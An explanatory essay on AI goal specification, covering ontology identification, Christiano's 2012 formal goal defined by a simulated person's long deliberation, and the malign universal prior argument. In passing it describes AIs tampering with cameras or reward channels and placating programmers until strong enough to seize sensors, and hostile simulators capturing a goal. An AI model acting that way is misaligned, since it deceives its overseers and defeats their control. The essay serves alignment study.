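# Defining an AI's goal as the output of a mathematically specified human deliberation

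## Why it is hard to point a goal at the world, and what a mathematical goal offers

AI alignment researchers study how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intended. Part of the field is about what goal a designer should write down. In one family of proposals, the designer writes a mathematical formula describing a person who thinks for a very long time in an idealised environment, with as much computing power as they like, and then gives an answer. The AI's goal is whatever that answer turns out to be. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano published an early and detailed version in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claimed it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences" when an AI pursues it without caveats, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

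The reason for such a roundabout goal is that direct goals are harder to write than they look. "Make people happy" fails because nobody can spell out happiness. Even a goal with no moral content is hard to write, because its terms have to refer to things in the world, and an AI has access to the world only through its own model of it. The problem of physical grounding is how to make a term in the goal refer to the intended thing and keep referring to it as the model changes.

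### The diamond maximiser

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An AI with a utility function chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers over the outcomes it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities.

Researchers often discuss grounding by imagining an AI whose utility function counts diamond. They chose diamond because its amount seems to have a crisp definition, the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification*, an encyclopaedia-style article on the forum LessWrong, also assumes the AI has unlimited computing power, which removes many other difficulties and makes it easier to focus on what the word "diamond" refers to.

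Such an AI needs hypotheses about its surroundings, and the usual idealisation lets it consider every hypothesis that a computer could run. Three definitions make this exact:

- A Turing machine is a mathematical description of a computer: a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. Whatever an ordinary program can compute, some Turing machine can compute too, so the two words are nearly interchangeable.
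- The description length of some data is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces them. A million zeros have a short description, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.
- The universal prior is a probability distribution over all computable explanations of data that gives shorter programs more weight. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves it. Nobody can compute the distribution exactly, since no general method can tell which programs will ever finish, but its definition is complete.

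AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by Marcus Hutter, keeps the programs that have correctly predicted its inputs, favours the short ones, and uses them to forecast the results of its actions. Suppose a designer wants AIXI to maximise diamond. The designer knows that a program's output is a prediction of the bits that will arrive from AIXI's webcam, but not what anything inside the program means. One of the best predictors may well contain a simulation of the world atom by atom, but in a format nobody specified, and there is no general rule for working out how much diamond an arbitrary program represents. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists this as one of the field's open problems and calls it ontology identification, where an "ontology" is the set of objects and states a model uses to describe the world.

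An obvious fix is to give the AI a model that its designers understand, such as one made of atoms, and to define diamond inside that model. This works until the AI learns better physics. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called the result an ontological crisis. The agent replaces its model, and a goal stated in terms of the old model may have no defined value in the new one. His example is an agent that maintains a set temperature in some region of space. In classical physics, the motion of atoms determines temperature, so the goal is a function of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the function has no input.

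De Blanc also proposed a fix. His method looks for a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one, so that the agent can apply its existing utility function to the translated states. The map should preserve as much structure as possible. If the agent translates a state into the other model, takes an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly the prediction that the first model gives directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells, aims to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that the corridor has five. The best of ten runs of a simple search produced a map that sends each end to the matching end and splits the middle cell about evenly between the two middle cells of the old model. The agent still heads for the right-hand end, as it should.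 But adding a cell leaves the model's structure almost intact, while moving from atoms to quantum fields changes it much more. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models.

*Ontology identification* describes a harder case. Suppose that the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and build an AI that can only consider hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms. The AI then collects evidence of quantum effects. None of its hypotheses describes our universe directly, so the simplest one that fits the evidence is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's webcam. The AI then tries to maximise diamond in the universe around this imagined computer, and it is hard to say what it would do in ours. If its goal had lost its meaning,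 the AI might at least stop, but instead it keeps pursuing a goal that refers to something nobody intended.

According to the article, changes in an AI's model of the world would cause trouble for its goal long before anyone discovered new physics. A realistic AI could not model the world atom by atom. It would use wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and it would switch to a more efficient representation whenever it found one. Each switch requires translating the goal, and some translations involve a value judgement, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon once the AI knows about neutrons. The AI could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is another term that has to refer to the right thing as the model changes. New physics could add to the problem, since physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and the article notes that further surprises are possible.

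### Goals defined on sensor readings

A designer can avoid these problems by scoring the AI on its inputs. A camera feed is a string of bits whatever the laws of physics turn out to be, so a goal defined only in terms of the feed still applies however the AI's model of the world changes. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids ontological crises this way, because it maximises the values it receives on a reward channel.

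But the designer cared about diamonds, and the feed was only a proxy for them. If the AI's goal is to receive pictures of diamonds, a device that takes over the webcam and displays such pictures serves that goal better than any amount of mining. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gave an early example of this kind of failure, in which an AI built around a reward button that users press when the AI pleases them might go on to fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers for its total reward. Penalties for tampering do not obviously help. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an AI that expects punishment for seizing its sensors has an incentive to placate its programmers until it is strong enough to seize the sensors safely.

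The same difficulty appears in machine learning, where the argument does not rely on idealised agents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planning algorithm that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some high-scoring plans will tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy humans whatever has happened to the real ones. The model may represent the tampering internally, but the people judging the plan see only the footage, which does not reveal it.

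Designers therefore face a choice between a goal about objects, which depends on a model that will change, and a goal about readings, which is stable but gives the AI a reason to corrupt the readings.

### What people would want on reflection

Even if the words in a goal could refer to the right things, someone would still have to decide what to ask for. Indirect normativity is the strategy of specifying an AI's goal by a procedure that would find the right values, instead of listing them. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who presents the strategy in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014) as a response to the fact that people may not know what they truly want or what is in their interest.

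Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known example. He introduces it through a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred really wants, which here is box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The proposal extends this idea from one missing fact to learning and moral growth in general, and from Fred to all of humankind. The AI is to act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that these extrapolated wishes agree.

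Yudkowsky supposes that an AI would extrapolate Fred's volition by taking some knowledge of Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain state, and applying "something complicated" to it. He acknowledges that calling a process an extrapolation of Fred's volition does not make it one, since somebody could attach the same label to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. He expects designers to teach a generally intelligent AI to do the extrapolating, and he thinks writing it out as an ordinary program is "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

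Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, a short essay on a site of explanatory articles about alignment, sums up the general idea by defining the utility of a possible world w as how good the essay's author would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. This is some progress, because the definition does not mention diamonds or happiness, but it still relies on the concepts "person" and "reflect", which are, if anything, less precise than "carbon". An AI with a model made of quantum fields would have to find the person in the model, separate the brain from the rest of the room, and decide which changes to the brain count as reflection and which count as damage. It would also have to describe w in a form that the person could judge.

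So indirect normativity alone reduces, perhaps drastically, how many things a designer has to define, but it doesn't remove the need for physical grounding. Soares and Fallenstein thought such ideas were hard to formalise and still largely a matter for philosophy, though they pointed to a sketch by Christiano as one possible method.

### A goal made of mathematics

Christiano wrote the reflection procedure itself as mathematics. If a computer program needs no input and eventually stops, its text determines its output, just as two numbers determine their product, whether or not anybody runs the program. A formal goal is a self-contained expression of this kind, ready for an AI to take as input.

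A formal goal is attractive because it seems to escape both halves of the designer's dilemma. If an AI's theory of physics changes from atoms to quantum fields, or to something stranger, the AI does not have to translate the phrase "the output of program P", because P is defined by symbols and rules, without reference to anything physical. The AI also cannot tamper with P's output. It could seize a computer running P and change what the screen shows, but the goal does not refer to the screen. The output is a mathematical fact, like the product of 7 and 8, so no action can change it.

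The definition has these advantages only once somebody has written it. To simulate a particular person, P's text must contain some information about that person, and this information has to come from the physical world. The proposals typically include recorded data and use description length or the universal prior to pick out a short program that accounts for the data, in the hope that the program is a model of the person.

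A definition can also be complete and still leave an AI knowing very little about the value it defines. Defining a value, computing it and estimating it are different tasks. For example, "the trillionth decimal digit of π" is a complete definition, but computing that digit takes a great deal of machine time. To someone who has neither computed it nor looked it up, each of the ten digits is about equally likely.

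Adding up the first trillion terms of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., where the nth term is 1/n², would also take a long time if done one term at a time. But a minute with a pencil is enough to show that the total lies between 1.25 and 2. The first two terms already add up to 1.25. Each term after the first is smaller than 1/(n−1) − 1/n, and when these differences are added, everything cancels except the beginning and the end, which leaves slightly less than 1. Adding the first term keeps the total below 2. The structure of the sum lets a reasoner estimate it without doing the full computation, but no one knows of a comparable shortcut to even a rough guess at the digit.

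These proposals give the imagined person unlimited computing power, so no physical machine could compute the value. An AI with such a goal would have to estimate it, and how good the estimates could be depends largely on whether the outcome of a long human deliberation is more like the sum or more like the digit. People predict one another's considered judgements with moderate success, which gives some reason for hope. It is much less clear whether they could predict a judgement reached after an immensely long time, in conditions that no human being has ever experienced.

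This kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. It concerns facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has lacked the computing power to work out. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate it with a box containing an elaborate chain-reaction machine, which takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. A reasoner might know every part of the machine and still be unable to tell which chute the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory cannot describe this reasoner, because it assumes that anyone who knows the machine also knows everything that follows from its design. According to Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, even an AI with immense computing power would face logical uncertainty if its surroundings contained other agents that were good at modelling. An AI with a formal goal is similarly uncertain about its own utility function, because that function depends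 on a process with far more computing power than the AI has.

Any proposal of this type therefore raises two questions. The first is where it still refers to the world. It may do so in the recorded data, in the choice of the person, or in the link between the program's output and the AI's actions. Every proposal has to supply that link somehow, because mathematics already fixes the output and it would be odd for the AI to try to increase it. The second question is whether an AI could find out enough about the output to act on it. If the output is as hard to guess as the trillionth digit of π, the AI could keep its goal through every revolution in physics and never have grounds to prefer one action to another.

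## Christiano's 2012 definition, step by step

Christiano published his definition on his blog, Ordinary Ideas, on 21 April 2012. He had written most of it while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed. The post starts from an informal picture of somebody thinking for a hundred years and then giving an answer. The formal version drops the hundred years and gives the thinker a computer with unlimited time and memory. Writing this down requires a model of the person, a model of the computer, a way to connect them, and a rule for reading off the result.

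### The construction

Christiano calls the model of the person H. Given everything that has appeared on the person's screen so far, H returns what they would type next. H does not have to work like a brain internally, as long as it responds as the person would. To obtain H, the designers record a real person in detail, using neuroimaging in the original proposal, and define H as the simplest program that accounts for the recording. *Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes the same method. Whether the simplest such program would behave like the person is a hard question, but the rest of the construction takes H as given.

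T is the computer, and it is much easier to define. Christiano told readers that the textbook definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would be enough, as would a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. Like any interpreter, T only runs what its user types. One reader had worried that an ideal computer would be as hard to specify as a safe question-answering AI, because it might alter its user to make an explanation easier, or create minds while thinking. With T, these dangers arise only if the user writes a program that causes them.

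H and T take turns through a terminal, which here means only that each receives the other's output as a string of symbols. In outline, with an invented command called "submit" to mark the final answer, the definition looks like this:

```
recording = bits recorded from one real person        # data

H = the shortest program that accounts for recording  # mathematics applied to data
T = an interpreter with unlimited memory and time     # mathematics

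shown = [opening screen]
typed = []

repeat:
    add H(shown) to typed          # the person reads, then types
    if the last entry is "submit v":
        return v                   # this value is U
    add T(typed) to shown          # the computer responds
```

U has a value even if nobody runs this process. The opening screen and H determine the first thing the person types, that entry and T determine the second screen, and so on. If the exchange ever reaches "submit", U is the number that comes with the command. A real person might not respond the same way twice, so H may have to give probabilities instead of a single reply. In that case, U could be the average over all possible exchanges.

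Only `recording` comes from the physical world. T, the loop and the rule for reading off U are pure mathematics. H is a mixture, because it applies a mathematical criterion, "the shortest program that accounts for", to a physical record. To base the goal on somebody else, the designers would change only the recording.

The definition avoids the word "person" by using data from a scan instead. The designers can choose someone and scan them without a theory of what a person is, and the definition contains only the resulting bits. Those bits are its only reference to the world, so a great deal depends on whether they single out the right program.

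The designers also have to make two less obvious choices. They have to pick a programming language, since which program is shortest depends on the language. They also have to write the opening screen. Its text is just a string of symbols, so it works only if H responds to it as an English speaker would and the person understands what the exercise is for. The simplest way to ensure this would presumably be to explain the plan to the real person before making the recording.

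### Whether U is a function or a number

Readers have disagreed about what kind of thing U is. On the most natural reading, the person reflects for a long time and then writes down a utility function, which the AI uses to score possible worlds. *Superintelligence 21* summarises Bostrom's account this way, with a virtual human who reports a value function. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about Bostrom's book, likewise takes U to be whatever utility function the modelled brain comes up with. Soon after the original post appeared, one reader trying to restate it treated U as a function from descriptions of the universe to scores between 0 and 1.

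Christiano wrote in 2012 that the process would probably output a number, which the AI would try to control, rather than a goal specification. U is therefore the result of a computation that takes no input. This makes "utility function" a slightly misleading name for it, since a function normally takes an argument.

The difference matters because an input needs a format. If U scored worlds, the designers would have to choose a notation for describing a world, and the AI would have to translate its own model into that notation, whatever form the model took. The diamond problem, which the rest of the definition avoids, would then return at the input.

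Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, from Christiano's series of essays on AI control, describes a way to make the input smaller. Besides its function of worlds, the essay defines a function U′ that takes an action and returns how good the author would judge the action to be after idealised reflection. Worlds are massive objects, and a person might have to change a great deal before they could judge one, while actions are "close to home". To maximise expected utility over worlds, the designers would also have to say how probable each world is and what it means for an action to bring one about. With U′, they can leave both questions to the reflecting person. That person needs to understand an action's consequences only as well as the AI does, because a benefit that the AI can't anticipate doesn't affect its choice.

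The 2012 definition goes further and takes no input, so its output is a single number. That number can guide an AI because the people inside the definition can use T to simulate the AI and its surroundings and see what the AI does before they decide which number to submit.

Suppose they conclude that the AI ought to replace itself with an agent of a different design. They can simulate the AI, submit 1 if it makes the replacement, and submit 0 if it doesn't. If the AI can foresee this policy, it has a reason to comply. Christiano used a similar example and hoped that the people inside could steer the AI's behaviour in detail this way. They could watch the AI reasoning about them while they decided how to reward it. All of this assumes that an AI can sensibly try to raise a number that is already mathematically fixed. That is a problem for decision theory, and the definition does not settle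 it.

So it is too narrow to say that the people inside choose a utility function. They could settle on a function V, find our world in a simulation, apply V to it and submit the result. But they might prefer to score the AI on a single decision, or on how it reasons, without completing a general account of what is valuable.

One participant in the discussion doubted that a number could be enough, expecting that no self-contained description could capture the world or human values and that any solution would have to include the process of making observations. The objection has some merit. The number version still has to be connected to the actual world, and the people inside the definition have to do this by picking out our Earth and this particular AI from everything that T can simulate. They have human concepts and unlimited computing power, which is more than the designers have. But H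 receives only what T puts on the screen, so whatever these people learn about our world has to come from the person's memories, data the designers supplied, or simulations.

### From one person to a research community

One reader objected to the informal version, in which a person thinks for a hundred years, by imagining being kidnapped, shut in a box and told to spend the rest of life answering an obvious moral question. The prisoner might become resentful, fall mentally ill after the first ten years, and give a wrong answer out of spite. An accurate simulation would do the same, because the experience would feel the same from the inside. The designers also could not simply cut out the parts of the brain that produce boredom and resentment.

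Christiano replied that this overlooks the person's unlimited computing power, which means they do not have to work in a bare box. He expected that one of their first projects would be to create an extremely pleasant environment to work in, and another would be to create a community to work alongside them. Its members could be emulations (programs that behave as a particular mind does) of the person or of other people, or they could be people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

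These projects are less far-fetched than they sound, because T can run many methods that are far too slow for a real machine. Suppose the designers leave the original recording in T's memory. The person can then look for a copy of themselves with a search much like the one that defines H. The search lists programs in order of length, runs each for some enormous number of steps, and keeps the first whose output accounts for the recording. There are about 10^301 strings of a thousand bits, so searching even those is hopeless on Earth, and a model of a brain would surely need a much longer program. But T has no limit on computation, so the person sees the answer on the next screen.

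The person might search for other people in a similar way, using candidate laws of physics instead of candidate minds. They would simulate a great many universes and look through them for a planet like ours. One reader thought no moral human would do this, since the search would also create worlds full of misery.

Once the first person has colleagues, they no longer have to answer the question alone, but they do need to found a research community that can answer it. The community can work for as long as it likes, developing philosophy and mathematics or working out how to build better minds. Much depends on the start, because the founder has nobody to catch mistakes and has to turn a group of emulations into a productive society while keeping everyone's values steady. One reader considered this far too hard for a single person.

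H models somebody alive today, and a reader asked what would happen once humans had modified themselves into something quite different. The reply was that H only starts the bootstrapping, and that T may eventually run many exotic simulations, including simulations of the minds that humans become. The reader objected that nobody actually runs these simulations, so U would become more and more obsolete. This confuses U with an estimate of U. The people in the definition can study any future they can simulate, and their conclusions are part of what U is whether or not anybody computes them, although an AI's estimate of those conclusions could become out of date.

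### Programs that never stop

Because the computer is unlimited, it could loop forever if the person types a program with a mistake in it. T would then never produce another screen, the exchange would never reach "submit", and U would have no value. The designers could set U to zero in such cases, but then the AI would have nothing to gain from any action. Christiano recognised in his post that an accidentally hung terminal could be catastrophic, and he called for some care in defining what T does.

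This puzzled a reader who was used to programming in Python, where a looping program is only a nuisance because the programmer can stop it and start again. Christiano pointed out that programmers stop such a program because it has taken more than a few seconds, not because they have detected the loop. In the outline above, H's next entry depends on T's next screen, so no time passes for the person while T is working, and the person cannot interrupt it.

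T could interrupt programs automatically, but it has no reliable way to recognise the ones that loop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If a checker could always give the right answer, someone could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts a loop. Either way the prediction would be wrong, so no such checker can exist. People using T could write self-referring programs of this kind about any safeguard inside T, so Christiano accepted that complete protection was impossible.

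A time limit is cruder but always works. T could cut off any program that would take more than a million years on an ordinary computer, and Christiano agreed that this would protect the person from hanging the terminal by accident. He did not want the limit to be permanent, though, because the person should ultimately be able to run programs that take any amount of computation. The searches that produce colleagues and simulated Earths would take far longer than a million years. A much larger limit would still require the designers to guess how much computation a far more advanced research community will need. The obvious compromise is to let the person lift the limit once they know what they are doing, but after that a single mistake could again leave U without a value.

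One reader suggested keeping the limit and adding a halting oracle to T, an imaginary component that answers, in one step, whether a given ordinary program will stop. No real machine could contain one, but T is not a real machine, and the oracle's answers can be defined mathematically. A short program with an oracle can determine what an arbitrarily long one would produce. To learn whether a binary digit of the result is 1, the person writes a version of the long program that stops if the digit is 1 and loops otherwise, then asks the oracle whether this version stops. Repeating this for each digit gives the whole result without running the long program.

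The oracle would not help with programs that consult it, because Turing's argument applies to those too, but the time limit would still stop them. The oracle would also make U harder for the AI to reason about. The reader who proposed it thought this increase was small compared with the difficulty already in the definition. That is plausible, but as much because the original difficulty is so large as because the oracle adds little. Neither the oracle nor the time limit would help if every program stopped but the person, being comfortable and in no hurry, never submitted an answer.

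### Leaving the work to imaginary researchers

Some readers felt that the construction avoided the real work. One called it superficial to want many simulated people to solve a problem that living people could try to solve now, and compared it to responding to global warming by building a city on the moon devoted to solving global warming. The plan could make sense only for a team that was desperately short of time but had enormous computing power.

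The reply was that the plan does not require enormous computing power. An AI can have the goal of following the output of program X without ever running X, because it only needs to reason about what X is likely to output. The designers could therefore give this goal to an AI that begins on weak hardware and improves itself. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* likewise compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which nobody could count, though a theorem gives a close estimate. Another participant suspected that in practice the AI would have to run X after all, and might use up the universe to do it.

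The reply answers the hardware objection, at least in principle, but not the charge that the strategy avoids the work. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* also makes this charge, calling the strategy "a kicking of the can down the road". Philosophers disagree about the methods of ethics as well as its conclusions, so specifying a way to find the right values is not obviously easier than listing them. The post adds that decisions about the simulation can hide value judgements. For instance, hunger makes people less charitable, but the capacity to feel it may be part of what makes them compassionate, so whoever builds the model has to decide whether to include it.

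In Christiano's 2012 definition, the people inside the simulation decide when the process ends. They can also choose their own method of ethics, or revise it halfway through. The designers therefore have fewer decisions to make than is implied by the post's objection that Christiano has replaced the question of right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. The decisions that remain, such as whom to record and what the recording should capture, could well affect the outcome.

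Christiano also put the philosophy off because he thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should concentrate on avoiding death and delegate what philosophical work they could to someone on a more relaxed schedule. The comparison with the moon doesn't account for this, because a lunar city would use money and labour that people need on Earth, whereas defining simulated researchers takes almost none of either. The large demand on resources comes later, when an AI has to work out what the researchers would say.

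### Christiano's verdict, then and later

When Christiano announced the post, he said that nobody would want to run an AI with the values it laid out. He valued their precision because it let people state their objections concretely and begin to deal with them. He thought the definition met the standard of "not terrible", which rules out only the obvious disasters, so a goal can meet it and still have a fatal flaw that nobody has noticed.

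*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* suggests one candidate for such a flaw. The deliberation might end with a utility function that is close to the right one but not identical to it. A measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises for it (Goodhart's law), so a powerful AI could use the small discrepancy to produce a very different world. The objection is weaker if U is a number, because the people inside can then simulate what the AI has done and lower its score if they dislike the result. They don't have to write down a function and trust it to stay accurate when the AI optimises for it. This doesn't help if their considered view of what is good is mistaken.

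When a reader later asked what to call the proposal, which some people had nicknamed "Paul-boxing", Christiano separated it into two ideas. The first was to put a human in a box and model them as the simplest program consistent with their observed inputs and outputs. He regarded this as mostly superseded and said that the box had never really been necessary. The second, which he called explicit extrapolation, was to extrapolate a person's values by seeing what they would actually do in a favourable environment. He thought this was probably the more important idea, if less colourful. The extrapolation is explicit because it is a definite sequence of events in which a person sits down at a terminal and starts working, whereas Yudkowsky had not spelled out the extrapolation.

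In the same exchange he warned against trying to capture values directly, whether through a model of a mind or a description in words. He thought it better to use such imperfect descriptions to express an instruction like "do whatever it is that people want", and to have the AI ask people when the time comes, perhaps in a hypothetical simulation. Such an instruction can still work despite errors that would ruin a direct statement of what is valuable.

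The two halves of the 2012 proposal can be separated, because T, the terminal and the final number would work with any H. But the half that Christiano called superseded contains the recording, which is the definition's only direct link to the physical world. Anyone who wants explicit extrapolation without the boxed person still has to tell an AI whose deliberation to extrapolate.

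## Specifying one person from recorded data

Christiano's 2012 definition uses a recording of a real person to specify H, the model of that person. The designers can check for themselves that they have recorded the right person. It is much harder to check that the program responds correctly to inputs the person never received. The recording might cover a few months in a laboratory, while H has to read screens from a computer with unlimited computing power, perhaps for thousands of years. The recording contains no direct evidence of how the person would respond to those screens, so the designers are relying on the shortest program that fits the recording to keep behaving like the person after it ends.

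### What a recording can pin down

Infinitely many programs reproduce any recording. One prints the recorded bits and stops, while another prints them and then types "submit 1". Both must contain the whole recording, so a program that generates the same bits from a compact model of the person would be shorter. People prefer Newton's laws to a table of planetary positions for much the same reason, and the laws also predict positions missing from the table. The hope is that a compact model of a person would similarly predict the person's responses to new screens.

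This comparison sets a minimum size for the recording. Suppose a detailed model of one brain takes 10^13 bits, an invented round number equal to a little over a terabyte. If the recording contains less information than that, a program that stores it is shorter than the brain model. At ten bits per second, a generous estimate, a person would have to type for about 30,000 years to produce 10^13 bits. The shortest program that reproduces a record of behaviour alone would therefore be something cruder than a brain model, perhaps a general model of how people write plus a list of this person's habits. Brain scans supply data much faster than typing, but the shortest program then has to model the scanner as well as the brain, and the designers need a rule for turning predicted scanner readings into typed replies.

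Another worry is that minds are fragile, so a model with a small mistake might behave like a damaged brain. Christiano replied in a forum discussion, *What is paul-boxing?*, that fragility makes a person easier to specify, because if a small error leads to bad predictions, observers can quickly rule out the faulty model by watching the person. Somebody had compared minds to computers, which do nothing useful after a few random bit flips. Christiano thought this had little relevance to predicting a computer, unless one expects some of its bits to flip.

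A rough calculation supports him. Suppose an error changes one keystroke in a thousand, at random moments. The chance that it leaves no trace in 10,000 recorded keystrokes is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But this assumes the error is as likely to show up during the recording as later. A model might match the person throughout the laboratory sessions and go wrong only after a thousand years of reflection, or on first meeting a copy of itself, and a recording of an ordinary life would not reveal such errors. The reply also applies only to faulty models of the person, while other programs reproduce the recording perfectly without modeling a person.

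### The whole universe as the shortest program

Christiano described such programs in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), four months before he published the definition. He considers a deterministic universe with a short description, where the best specification of a person's behaviour might consist essentially of that description followed by instructions for finding the recorded bits inside the simulated universe. Such a program reproduces the recording without isolating the person from everything else.

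Suppose that the laws of physics, the starting state and the address take 10^4 bits altogether, another invented figure. Under the universal prior, the comparison with the brain model is:

```
weight of the brain model          = 2^(-10^13)
weight of the universe and address = 2^(-10^4)

ratio = 2^(10^13 - 10^4), or about 10^(3 × 10^12)
```

The universe is ahead by a factor with about three trillion digits. If H is simply the shortest program, the brain model loses outright.

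A universe could have a shorter description than one of the brains in it. If the universe is deterministic, the details of the brain follow from the laws and the starting state, so the program doesn't have to list them. The program also has to locate the brain, but fewer than a thousand bits would be enough to specify any place and time in the history of the observable universe, to within the smallest length and duration physicists normally discuss.

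The rest of the address must specify how to read a recording from the matter at that location. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) expects this part to be very complicated (the Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior). Randomness would also narrow the gap. If chance events helped to shape the person, the program has to list their outcomes, and the details of the brain again take many bits to specify. The real difference could be far smaller than in the example, but even a hundred bits means a factor of about 10^30.

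This matters because the universe program cannot do H's job. H has to accept a screen and return what the person would type, but the universe program takes no input and only outputs what happens at its address. If the technicians switch off the scanner when the last session ends, the program continues the recording with whatever a switched-off scanner produces, perhaps a string of zeros, no matter what T, the idealised computer, displays. To make it respond, the designers would have to specify which atoms to move so that new text appears in front of the simulated person, and which later movements count as typing. This would require defining "screen" and "key" in terms of the program's own physics, which is the diamond maximiser's problem again.

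### Programs that contain other agents

Xu lists four kinds of program that could predict what somebody types. They could simulate the person and the immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, the universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. The last kind may not be the longest, because computing something indirectly can take a shorter program. As an example, Xu imagines a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the command that executes text. If the invented language had a safety feature that ordinary Python lacks, nearly all the shortest programs would bypass it.

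*Hazards for formal specifications* had already raised the possibility that an agent with far greater resources could simulate the experiment in which the designers record the person. If this agent can also alter the person's surroundings, it can control the result without the person noticing. Christiano developed the idea into a general argument about the universal prior in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), and Xu later worked it out with examples. It goes roughly as follows:

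1. Some very short programs simulate simple universes for an enormous time. The universal prior does not penalise slow programs, and intelligent life evolves in some of these universes.
2. The inhabitants discover that their physics has a short description. They conclude that events in their universe affect the predictions that anyone elsewhere would get from the universal prior.
3. They look for civilisations that base important decisions on such predictions, and simulate them to find out what data they have.
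4. They write the same data into parts of their own universe that a short program might read as its output. Some short program containing them now reproduces the data.
5. When an important decision depends on what comes next, they write the continuation that suits them.

For H, the data are the recording and the continuation is everything that H types. The simulators would reproduce the laboratory sessions faithfully and then substitute their own typing for H's, so the number they submitted would be U. Because T is deterministic, they could work out each screen from what they had already typed, without receiving it.

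Simulators would also have a strong motive, since U is the goal of a powerful AI. Xu mentions Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could use the universal prior to construct a utility function for the entire future. Xu thinks this function would probably represent some simulated universe, because such an important decision would attract simulators.

To estimate the length of a program with such inhabitants, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers who compete to write short code have fitted its rules into six bytes. Xu adds eight bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and two for a way of reading out a cell. The total is 16 bytes, and he suggests a range of 10 to 1,000. But he thinks it takes at least a million bytes to identify an important decision and the version of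 the universal prior behind it. The eight bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, since nobody has found a pattern of any size that produces intelligent life in the game.

Simulators can also predict more successfully than an impartial program by ignoring cases that don't interest them. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given civilisation, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on those cases, the civilisation gains a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits.

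### Whether simulators could capture H

According to *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, simulators cannot deliberately control the output of the program containing them because they cannot see it. If a Turing machine has a separate output tape, the rules for writing on it are independent of the rules that run the simulated universe. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. The discussion below the post gives an example with 80 such rules, each of which could equally well write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The simulators would have to guess among 3^80 possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty.

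Christiano answered that this ignorance does not favour the ordinary explanation, since hardly any output rules read the data from one particular camera on Earth either. In a universe that runs on the Game of Life, a file on an old hard drive would be a messy pattern of moving cells, so a program that extracts it would have to be complicated. A civilisation can write the same message in many places, such as star-sized clumps of matter or exceptionally energetic events. It succeeds if more output rules pick up its message than pick up the camera's data.

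This seems a good answer, because only the relative lengths of programs matter. The critic also doubted that a rational civilisation would make the attempt when it has so little idea what would work. Christiano thinks that attempts take few resources, and that even a civilisation with a 1% chance of trying loses only about 7 bits. So the disagreement is mostly about how much alien civilisations would care about universes they will never see, and neither side has much evidence about that.

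In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist objected that simulators inside a program cannot use the universal prior, or simulate anyone who does, because no program can compute it. The civilisations they can simulate must use approximations, and a practical approximation would favour programs that finish quickly, which excludes programs that simulate whole universes. The simulators could therefore influence only the exact prior, whose users they could not reason about. One commenter replied that partial understanding is often enough. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government.

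The computability objection is weaker against a formal goal than against a working predictor. Designers can write down the definition of H without computing it, so they can use the exact criterion, which includes slow programs. The recording is an ordinary file, and simulators of our world can copy it without computing any prior. But they still have to work out which number to submit, which means predicting an AI that is itself reasoning about what they will submit. nostalgebraist doubts that anyone could foresee by simulation how such a loop would end, because a simulation that contains its own simulator always runs behind.

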